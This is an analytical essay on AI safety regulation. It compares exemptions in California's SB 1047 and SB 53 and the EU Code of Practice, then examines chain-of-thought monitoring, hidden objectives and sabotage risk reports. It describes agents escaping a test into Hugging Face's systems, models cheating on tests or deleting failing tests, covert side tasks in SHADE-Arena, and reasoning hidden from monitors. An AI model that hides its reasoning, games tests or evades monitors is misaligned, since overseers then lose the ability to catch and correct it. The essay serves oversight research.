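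California's SB 1047 once contained the clearest exemption of this kind. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent AI catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it that September. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million.

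### The limited duty exemption in SB 1047

A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could give reasonable assurance that its model did not have a "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. The bill defined this as the ability to enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
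- at least $500 million of damage from an AI model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for later changes, such as further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts retrained the model to bring it out.

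Before training, a developer could claim the exemption by determining that the planned model would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had the exemption. After training, it could claim the exemption based on tests, and had to send the methods and results to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

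An exempt developer did not have to meet the bill's standard for protecting the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, certify its compliance every year or add safeguards before release. In return, it had to certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury. Memo 25-21 requires far less of a US federal agency, whose written determination need not contain any test results.

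Under the bill, a developer that had claimed an exemption by honest mistake before training could report the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the full rules. An exemption was invalid if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A problem counted as foreseeable if a standards body or the developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release, even if the developer's own tests had not found it.

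### Why the Assembly removed it

The exemption was dropped at the bill's first committee in the Assembly, the lower house. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it exists. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and saw a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train the model until the developer had decided whether it did.

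The bill's text only partly supports this objection, because developers did not have to claim the exemption before training. A developer could instead put the required protections in place, train and test the model, and then claim the exemption. The Chamber's objection is stronger for claims made before training, because any comparison with a model that nobody has built yet is a forecast.

The committee's other reason was that the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so exempting some of them from every duty made little sense. But the committee conceded that models of this size might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the size threshold from 2027, which would have moved the decision from the developer to a regulator.

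The committee approved the amended bill by eight votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. A developer could still argue that its model was incapable of serious harm, but only as the conclusion of a mandatory risk assessment. From January 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing the model. The change would have made developers of clearly weaker models do some unnecessary work, though a company that spends $100 million on computing power can probably afford a basic risk assessment.

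The committee also found two less obvious loopholes in the bill. The bill counted copies of a model as "derivative" and exempted them from most duties, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and treated the copy as exempt. The bill also counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. This definition includes a removal test, and the committee thought it excused too much. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead.

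The committee narrowed that clause to information that is publicly available anyway, and admitted that this was imperfect too. Information found online may have come from another advanced AI model. If so, each developer could point to the other's output as proof that its own model adds nothing.

### The veto and SB 53

The bill no longer contained the exemption when it reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024), he objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved in critical decisions. He also warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon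 Valley* (2024).

A law that followed the governor's first objection would look more like the EU's list of high-risk uses. Unlike under SB 1047, a developer could then seek an exemption by arguing that nobody deploys its model in a high-risk setting or lets it influence a critical decision.

SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, instead relieves some developers of duties because of their size. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, only large developers must have a safety framework, and developers with revenue below $500 million file a less demanding transparency report. Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, but it is a rough guide to danger, since a company with little revenue and rich investors could train a very capable model.

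SB 53 also covers models that are kept from customers. According to the California Legislature, the law provides a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The law prohibits false or misleading statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The June draft of SB 1047 was less lenient about mistaken exemptions, because a developer that had wrongly claimed one before training also had to stop operating the model.

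### Two comparisons in the EU Code of Practice

The EU kept exemptions based on comparison. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have extra duties under the AI Act. They can show how they meet these duties by signing the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

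The Code lifts its security commitment for any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that the public can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. Unlike most exemption claims in other fields, the claim that a model is inferior tends to become truer with time, because downloadable models keep improving while a finished model stays the same unless its developer upgrades it.

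The exemption is weak because the Code does not define "inferior". A model might be worse than a freely available rival at mathematics and general knowledge but better at designing proteins, so a thief interested in biology would still want it. The Code also does not specifically require developers to justify this exemption in their report to the AI Office.

It is stricter about models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, such as cyberattacks, a developer must meet three conditions:

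- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of both general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this if the model is the developer's own, but for another company's model the developer would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. The developer must also leave a margin for measurement errors and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

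If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to have it tested by independent outside evaluators or give such evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary. The developer must still do the internal risk assessment. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it was exempt from.

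A newer reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment. This should stop a developer from relying on one old assessment for a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. If five successive models each scored 2% above their predecessor, the fifth would score about 10% above the original.

Models already on sale when the EU published the Code in July 2025 are a weaker basis for comparison, because they can serve as references without a full assessment unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore avoid outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested.

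### Whether any of these rules accepts a claim of non-use

None of the exemptions in SB 1047, SB 53 or the Code depends on a claim that nobody uses a capability.

| Exemption | What the developer must show | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, before training | The model will be no more capable than one that lacks hazardous capabilities or is already exempt | Inferiority |
| SB 1047, after training | Tests give reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability | Absence |
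| SB 53, lighter reporting | The developer's revenue is below $500 million | Size of the company |
| Code, security duties | The model is less capable than one the public can download | Inferiority |
| Code, outside evaluation | The model is no riskier than a suitable reference model | Similarity or inferiority |

There is a good reason not to accept non-use as grounds for exempting the most capable models. A hiring tool does little harm if recruiters ignore it, but a developer can't promise that everyone who might get hold of a powerful model will leave a capability unused. A thief, or a customer who gets around the safeguards, may want the very capability that the developer doesn't need.

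Two passages in the Code come close to such a claim, though they affect how a developer tests rather than whether it tests. Developers must test a model in the conditions in which they expect people to use it, for instance with the same software tools. They must also consider how people already use similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own. A developer that can rule out connecting its model to laboratory equipment may therefore not have to test it with that equipment. But its testing must still match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, so ruling out a use by honest customers isn't enough.

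The other passage requires developers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their safety case depends on it. If a developer argues that its model is harmless even without a filter on its answers, it can test the filter lightly. The overflow alarm at the uranium plant could stay off the safety list for the same reason. As with the alarm, this is conditional, and if the developer later cites the filter as a reason to release a stronger model, it has to test the filter properly.

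### From "the model cannot" to "our safeguards prevent it"

That condition matters more now, because developers can no longer always argue that their models are too weak. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had. The company had not shown that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. The argument that the release was safe now depended on the protections rather than on the model's limited capabilities.

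To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, testers try to get its best possible performance by removing its safeguards, retraining it, giving it tools and letting it work for longer. If it still fails by a comfortable margin, the claim is fairly strong and holds wherever the model is used, at least until someone improves the model. A claim about safeguards holds only while they are in place, so testers have to attack them and check that they cover every way of accessing the model.

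The argument also depends on monitoring. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer uses the same filter but also monitors blocked requests and closes the account after five of them, the chance falls to about 5% (1 − 0.99^5), provided the person cannot open another account. A developer that tested the filter before release but did not monitor its use would know the 99% figure but not how many people were trying repeatedly.

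The Code requires something close to a removal test. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. If the difference is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. Non-reliance claims by federal agencies and New York employers do not include a description of such conditions.

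### What tests of behaviour cannot verify

Some claims about a model may be impossible to verify from its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, while evaluators usually see only its outputs. A model that hides a property during testing can produce the same outputs as a model that never had it.

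The argument's strength depends on how well a model can hide its objective. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A clean test result leaves that chance at 5% if such a model would always behave well under test, but lowers it to about 2.6% if the tests would expose half of such models. More tests of the same kind help only if they catch models that the earlier ones missed.

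Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular capability or treats groups differently. But these tests only partly support many claims of inability. One success shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot takes many failures and some reason to believe that it was trying. Retraining the model to perform the task can provide part of that reason, but it would not reveal what the model is trying to achieve.

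They are mistaken that California's SB 53 dropped SB 1047's civil penalties. SB 53 has a civil penalty, which the attorney general enforces, according to the California Legislature. Their claim that SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped outside verification of claims about it, including third-party safety determinations, is stronger, because the committee's amendments to SB 1047 would have made outside audits mandatory.

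### How much an assessor can see

Whether anyone can check a developer's claim depends largely on access. Seth and Sankarapu rank access on a five-level scale, from least to most. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the assessor can examine | Example of a question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural | The model's answers and actions | Can the model find a flaw in this software? |
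| Outside-the-box | Documents, such as test reports and training records | Did the developer run the tests it describes? |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as how likely the model was to give other answers | Did the model come close to a harmful answer? |
| White-box | The weights and the internal computation | Does the model's internal state conflict with what it writes? |
| State-embedded | Presumably all of this, from a position inside the company with government backing | Are the safeguards running today, including on internal work? |

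The pair compared the access that each law's evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of their seven main cases, evaluators lacked enough access for at least one claim. The pair judged that better access agreements could close the gap for the EU's rules, but that the tools evaluators now use at scale could not close it for SB 53. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, because the laws rarely specify what level of access a check would need.

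Under the EU Code, outside evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe", or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

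Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which researchers trained linear probes, which are simple detectors, on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but not enough for a verdict on a single response. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

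They also cite an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that others had hidden in a model. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. Since that team lacked more than one of the other teams' advantages, the result supports deeper access in general more than any particular tool.

The two want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and they want developers to extend the access they already voluntarily give evaluators. Evaluators could then use probes, compare a model before and after training, and run a removal test inside the model by swapping parts of its internal activity to see whether its answers change. The two do not claim that such methods are ready to replace behavioural tests.

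An evaluator who spends 20 days with a model before release can test a safeguard but cannot see whether staff switch it off a month later, or whether it ever covered the company's own experiments. An assessor placed inside the company could check both by looking at settings and logs as they change. However, every additional person with access to the weights is a security risk, and assessors who work beside a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them.

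### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows why a check before use may not be enough. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had wrongly thought the agents were isolated. It says monitoring would probably have caught them.

The lack of effective monitoring does not show that OpenAI had exempted the agents in writing. A company can fail to monitor a test because of cost, a technical fault or an oversight, and each would need a different remedy. But the belief that the agents were isolated was much like a claim that a capability is switched off, because if it had been true, the agents' hacking skills would have posed little danger to anyone outside the test.

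Isolation is therefore a poor reason to skip monitoring, since monitoring is one of the main ways to discover that isolation has failed. The EU Code requires developers to isolate models to protect against theft and escape, but its continuing "post-market" monitoring begins when a model goes on sale. A developer that ran agents on an unreleased model would still have to assess the model's risks, but would not yet have to carry out this monitoring.

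## Language models and reasoning that is not written down

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that the monitoring OpenAI thinks would have caught its agents at Hugging Face reads a model's *chain of thought*, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Reading this text is enough only if the model does not do its dangerous reasoning somewhere else. A developer that depends on such a monitor is therefore making a non-reliance claim, namely that the model does not rely on reasoning that nobody can read for any task hard enough to be dangerous.

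None of the laws described so far exempts a developer on this basis. Developers use the claim in their own safety arguments to justify accepting a monitor that reads text but does not look inside the network.

### Two places where a model can reason

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all of the most capable models, each layer can use the results of lower layers for the current token and earlier ones. Results do not travel back down the stack, so the model has to write a conclusion reached near the top as a token, and then read it, before the lower layers can build on it.

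*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this fact and compares the chain of thought to working memory. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

Suppose a model has 100 layers that can each do one step of a puzzle, and the puzzle takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write something down. A longer prompt would not raise this limit, because every token passes through the same 100 layers. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them.

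Researchers call this limit *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. In the example it is 100. It follows from the model's design, so researchers can estimate it without testing the model's behaviour. It is only an upper limit, though, and a model may be unable to use most of it.

### The argument for reading the text

The case for relying on the text has four premises:

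1. The most serious harms require plans with many steps that depend on each other.
2. A model cannot work through that many steps inside the network, so it has to write some of them down.
3. People, or other models that act as monitors, can understand what it writes.
4. The written part gives the plan away, and the monitor notices.

If all four are true, unseen reasoning is not enough to cause serious harm, and a developer can safely watch the text alone.

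Korbak and colleagues think the first premise probably holds for many severe risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself to outside computers. But they call it an open question, and they expect exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that already controls a power station might need very little planning to do damage.

The second premise has the best support, because it follows from the transformer's design. It would not hold for a model built differently.

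The third depends on habit. Models learn to write from human text, and so far they mostly use words in their chains of thought as people do, though nothing in their design forces them to. Korbak and colleagues warn that training which rewards only correct final answers could make the text less readable, and there are already signs of this. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published examples of agents' reasoning in a recent report on misbehaviour, it added plain-language "translations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

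The fourth premise is the weakest. A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part inside the network, even on a hard task. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend monitoring in addition to other safety methods. The conclusion that reading the text is sufficient goes further than their paper.

Opaque serial depth limits how long unwritten reasoning can be, but even a short piece of it can decide the outcome of a long task. Suppose an agent spends hours repairing a program and writes out its reasoning about every fault. At one point it can either fix a difficult fault or delete the test that detects it. That choice might take only a few steps, which would fit inside the network. The agent needed the chain of thought for the repair as a whole, but it also relied on unseen reasoning, because the result would have been different without that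 choice.

Models often write down more than they need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" when they were about to cheat. The researchers say nobody knows how much of this writing came from *necessity*, because the model could not do the task without it, and how much from a *propensity* to write. This matters for an exemption because the next round of training can remove a propensity.

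### Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a version of this argument. It rates the risk that Anthropic's models will sabotage important work as "very low but not negligible". One of the four claims behind that rating is that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, has "limited opaque reasoning" and limited ability to carry out long, complex plans. According to the report, the model is probably too weak at unseen reasoning to keep working out a complicated sabotage plan without leaving easily detected signs.

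Anthropic claims only that a model cannot do long step-by-step thinking without some of it appearing in the text. It has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and does not consider reading the text a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general.

Even this limited claim matters because Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. For more than 90% of its employees, a supervising model checks at least 10% of the edits Claude makes and the commands it runs in Claude Code, a programming tool. The supervising model flags about 10,000 items a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

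Such a system gets many chances to catch a complicated plan. Suppose the supervisor checks a random 10% of actions and recognises 91% of the harmful ones it checks, its detection rate on one set of simulated attacks. It would flag a single harmful action about 9% of the time, but would flag at least one of 20 harmful actions about 85% of the time. The real supervisor should do better because it also reads the earlier actions in a session, but a flag does not guarantee that a person will look. Anthropic accepts that the argument does not directly cover simple misbehaviour spread over many small actions, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, and relies on its other claims for such cases.

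### The evidence behind the claim

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from mathematics problems that the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. Opus 4.6 had a *time horizon* of 2.4 minutes, meaning that it solved half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. The time horizon rose to 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times.

The repetitions added no information, so the model was probably using the extra tokens for more calculation. Anthropic found that meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, also helps a little. It concludes that the model can do some reasoning unrelated to what it writes, but that this reasoning is much weaker than written reasoning because it runs almost entirely in parallel. The layer argument supports that conclusion.

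Opus 4.6 also scored highly without written reasoning on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems mostly take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this to the problems having leaked into the training data. If so, the score reflects memory. Testing a model without written reasoning therefore requires new problems. Even then, the test measures only what the model can work out, not whether it could recall a harmful plan from its training data.

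The second piece of evidence is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must secretly complete a side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning, which a monitor could read, and 16% of the time when it could not. Anthropic argues that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill would almost certainly be caught.

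That is convincing for repeated sabotage, because the chance of five successes in a row would be about one in 5,000 if attempts were independent. It is less reassuring for a single attempt, which has a nearly one in five chance of success.

The two figures also give little support to the premise that the model needs written reasoning for such tasks, since removing it lowered the model's success by only two points. Written reasoning may have made the model more capable but also easier to catch, with the two effects nearly cancelling out. To separate them, the testers would need to compare how often the model completed the side task with and without written reasoning, whether or not the monitor noticed.

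In the third test, Anthropic checked whether the wording of the model's reasoning carried hidden information. It replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. If the model had been storing information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have destroyed some of it. Anthropic expects the result to apply to other subjects, because mathematics is among those where a model would gain most from storing information this way.

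### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the claim but identifies a significant weakness in the analysis. It thinks a strong conclusion requires direct measurements of unseen reasoning by a model pushed to do its best, and these are mostly missing.

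The concern was based on METR's preliminary tests, in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models seemed able to evade monitoring competently some of the time with written reasoning turned off. METR had not yet run these tests on Opus 4.6 but expected it to succeed too. METR gives no success rate, so the result cannot be compared with Anthropic's 16%. Still, the tests undermine the assumption that a model needs to write out its reasoning to avoid detection.

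METR also doubts that mathematics is among the subjects where hidden reasoning would be most useful. A model deciding whether to cheat on a problem or give up has more reason to keep that decision out of the text, and the decision takes only simple reasoning. This is a good objection to the paraphrase test, because a model could write honest mathematics and still leave out why it chose to cheat. But Anthropic told the reviewers that in one evaluation, where the tasks were impossible to complete honestly, agents generally did reason about their cheating in the text.

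Anthropic also told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

The reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They were more confident in the overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, and METR wants it to be able only to make redactions in future.

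### How the picture changed by August

Anthropic has had to revisit the question as its models have improved. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, treats opaque reasoning and "secret keeping" as separate capabilities. In its August risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the change is not in itself evidence that its models had got better at unseen reasoning.

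The August report also raised a problem with training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi devotes a section to the exposure of the chain of thought to "grading pressure", which occurs when a model's reward in training depends partly on how its reasoning looks. The model may then learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader without changing what it does. In February, Anthropic had supported its claim about Opus 4.6 by stating that it did not directly reward its models in training for reasoning that looked a particular way. The developer of any model that did receive such rewards would have to make the case again with new tests.

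### What the tests can miss

Each of the main tests can give a reassuring result for a model that still relies on unseen reasoning.

| Test | Reassuring result | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the model answer without writing any reasoning | It fails on hard tasks | It may not be trying, or the harmful task may be easier than those in the test |
| Alter or delete part of the chain of thought | The answer changes, so the text matters | Unseen reasoning may matter as well |
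| Reword the chain of thought | Performance stays the same, so the exact wording carries no code | The text may be plain but incomplete |
| Plant a hint and see whether the model admits using it | It mentions the hint | It may leave out other influences |
| Disable part of the network's internal activity | The behaviour stays the same, so it does not depend on that part | Other parts may compensate |
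| Calculate opaque serial depth | The limit is low | A short calculation may be enough to cause harm |

In a well-known test from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they looked for a mention of the hint in its chain of thought. They found one 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

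Comparing answers with and without the hint is a removal test, so it shows fairly clearly that the hint influenced the answer, which the models usually didn't mention. But copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning, and the models could do it without writing about it. The study is therefore strong evidence that chains of thought are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that a model could hide a long plan. Both models are also old now. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, though less in the more powerful ones.

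Removing internal parts of a model comes closest to testing unseen reasoning directly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a small DeepSeek model examine computer code for security flaws. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with reporting a flaw. Holding that pattern at its average level while the model worked changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for five randomly chosen patterns.

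The identified pattern probably affected the verdicts, but disturbing the network in any way could have caused much of the change. The statistical evidence was borderline. Finding no change would have been even harder to interpret, because several parts of a network can do the same job and would have to be disabled together to reveal their effect.

Li and colleagues also found that a monitor can fail even when the text is available and readable. They gave a panel of three language models the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the small DeepSeek model, the panel agreed with human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Across three models, the panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

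In one case, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would cause a program to write more data than it had room for. The panel unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions all stop at the first null character. An intention to cheat may be much easier to spot than a technical mistake if the model states that intention openly. Still, the fourth premise can fail even if the second and third are true.

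In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the researchers added a hint from an authority. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the chain of thought had helped it.

### GPT-6 Astra

The second premise weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that the range of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Davies and Bearman, who quote both findings, add that Astra's reasoning appeared less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

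Astra is also considerably better than OpenAI's previous models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman think a model probably needs such control before it can deliberately make its reasoning unfaithful. They point out that having this ability does not prove that Astra's reasoning is misleading, since a model would still have to use it, and do so without harming its performance on the task.

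According to press reports, the cause may be that Astra is a "looped" transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the earlier example, running the 100 layers ten times would raise the opaque serial depth to 1,000, and the model could solve the entire puzzle without writing anything. A regulator who knew only that the model still produced a chain of thought would not notice the difference.

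The finding about tasks does not depend on whether those reports are right. If Astra can do more without writing, fewer tasks require it to write, whatever the reason. Its developer can still argue that the model usually writes down its reasoning, but that is now a claim about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. Supporting that claim requires evidence from many situations, including some in which the model would benefit from leaving something out.

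Other developers have reported smaller changes. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. After adjusting for text length, it found Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its chain of thought. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Mythos Preview when testers used the most effective prompt. These results come from the developers' own tests, which differ, so they do not show which company's models are easiest to monitor.

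### Whether a developer can stop measuring

Conversely, a developer could argue that if its safety case does not rest on reading the chain of thought, nobody needs to measure whether the text is still worth reading. The reasoning is the same as for the uranium plant's overflow alarm.

This can be reasonable, because testing takes time and a developer may have other safeguards that work equally well whatever the model writes. Korbak and colleagues also worry that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could hinder better approaches. Training that shapes a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer even if it made the chain of thought a little less informative, and they think a developer could justify that tradeoff.

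Their paper therefore allows an exemption. Once credible tests exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, "unless and until such evaluations demonstrably lack safety value" for the developer's specific use cases. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the developer, and limiting the exemption to specific uses should prevent a company from dropping the tests everywhere because they had no value in one product. But the paper does not specify what would count as a demonstration or who would judge it.

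The obvious way to show that reading a model's reasoning adds little is to compare a monitor that sees only the model's actions with one that also reads its reasoning, and find that the second catches no more misbehaviour. However, this comparison measures monitorability, so a developer would have to measure monitorability to show that it does not need to. The result would also apply only to the models and situations tested.

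A developer may rely on a model's written reasoning more than its safety case acknowledges. Korbak and colleagues describe how researchers read chains of thought to find out whether a model has memorised the answers to a test, whether the test software is broken and whether the model has detected that it is being tested. A safety case might not rely on monitoring after release and still depend on evaluation results that staff checked by reading chains of thought. To support its claim that it does not rely on the written reasoning, the developer would have to redo the safety case without any evidence that came from reading that reasoning.

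Backup safeguards also tend to look unnecessary until the main one fails, as the isolation of OpenAI's agents failed in July 2026. A developer that had stopped testing its monitor would not know whether the monitor would work in the next incident.

### Five proposed disclosures

Davies and Bearman want developers to keep reporting, either every quarter or with each new model. They propose five measures out of 21 candidates, which they scored on criteria such as how informative and how easy to verify each one is. Colleagues in the field checked the top choices, but Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the scores remain largely a matter of judgement.

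| Disclosure | What the developer would provide |
| --- | --- |
| Access and design | The raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system |
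| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

The first item now includes the architecture because of the concern about looped designs. Without knowing the architecture, an outsider could read everything a model wrote and still not know how much reasoning it had not written down. Access also lets outsiders repeat the developer's other measurements instead of trusting them.

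The two compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish, and rated all three as giving full disclosure on uplift and partial disclosure on the other four measures. This suggests the proposal is feasible. It also means the companies already report uplift, the measure most relevant to the exemption in the 2025 paper.

A fall in uplift can have different causes. Suppose one monitor catches 70 of 100 harmful actions without the chain of thought and 90 with it, an uplift of 20 points. For the next model, the uplift is only 2 points. If the detection rates are 90 and 92, monitoring of actions has improved and the chain of thought matters less. If they are 70 and 72, the chain of thought has become less useful and monitoring of actions has not improved. Only in the first case would a developer have grounds to stop reporting on legibility and faithfulness, and it should still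 report both detection rates in case a later model is different.

The average may also hide the cases that matter most. The text could be no help to a monitor in 95 routine scenarios but provide the only warning in five that involve careful deception. Davies and Bearman ask developers to report uplift separately for each type of threat, which would help if those types included careful deception.

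Davies and Bearman deliberately do not prescribe particular tests, because developers could train their models to score well on a fixed test and better methods may appear. But companies would then go on using different tests, which Davies and Bearman themselves complain makes current reports hard to compare. Their five disclosures would show whether one company's models were becoming harder to monitor, if it kept the same method, but would be less useful for comparing companies.

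Disclosure does not oblige anyone to act, either. OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted considerable criticism and released the model anyway. A proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, goes further. As Davies and Bearman describe it, developers would report opaque serial depth, with outside verification, and publish a policy on which designs could make models harder to monitor and what evidence would rule that out. Before building a model, a developer would have to say what would count against its claim.
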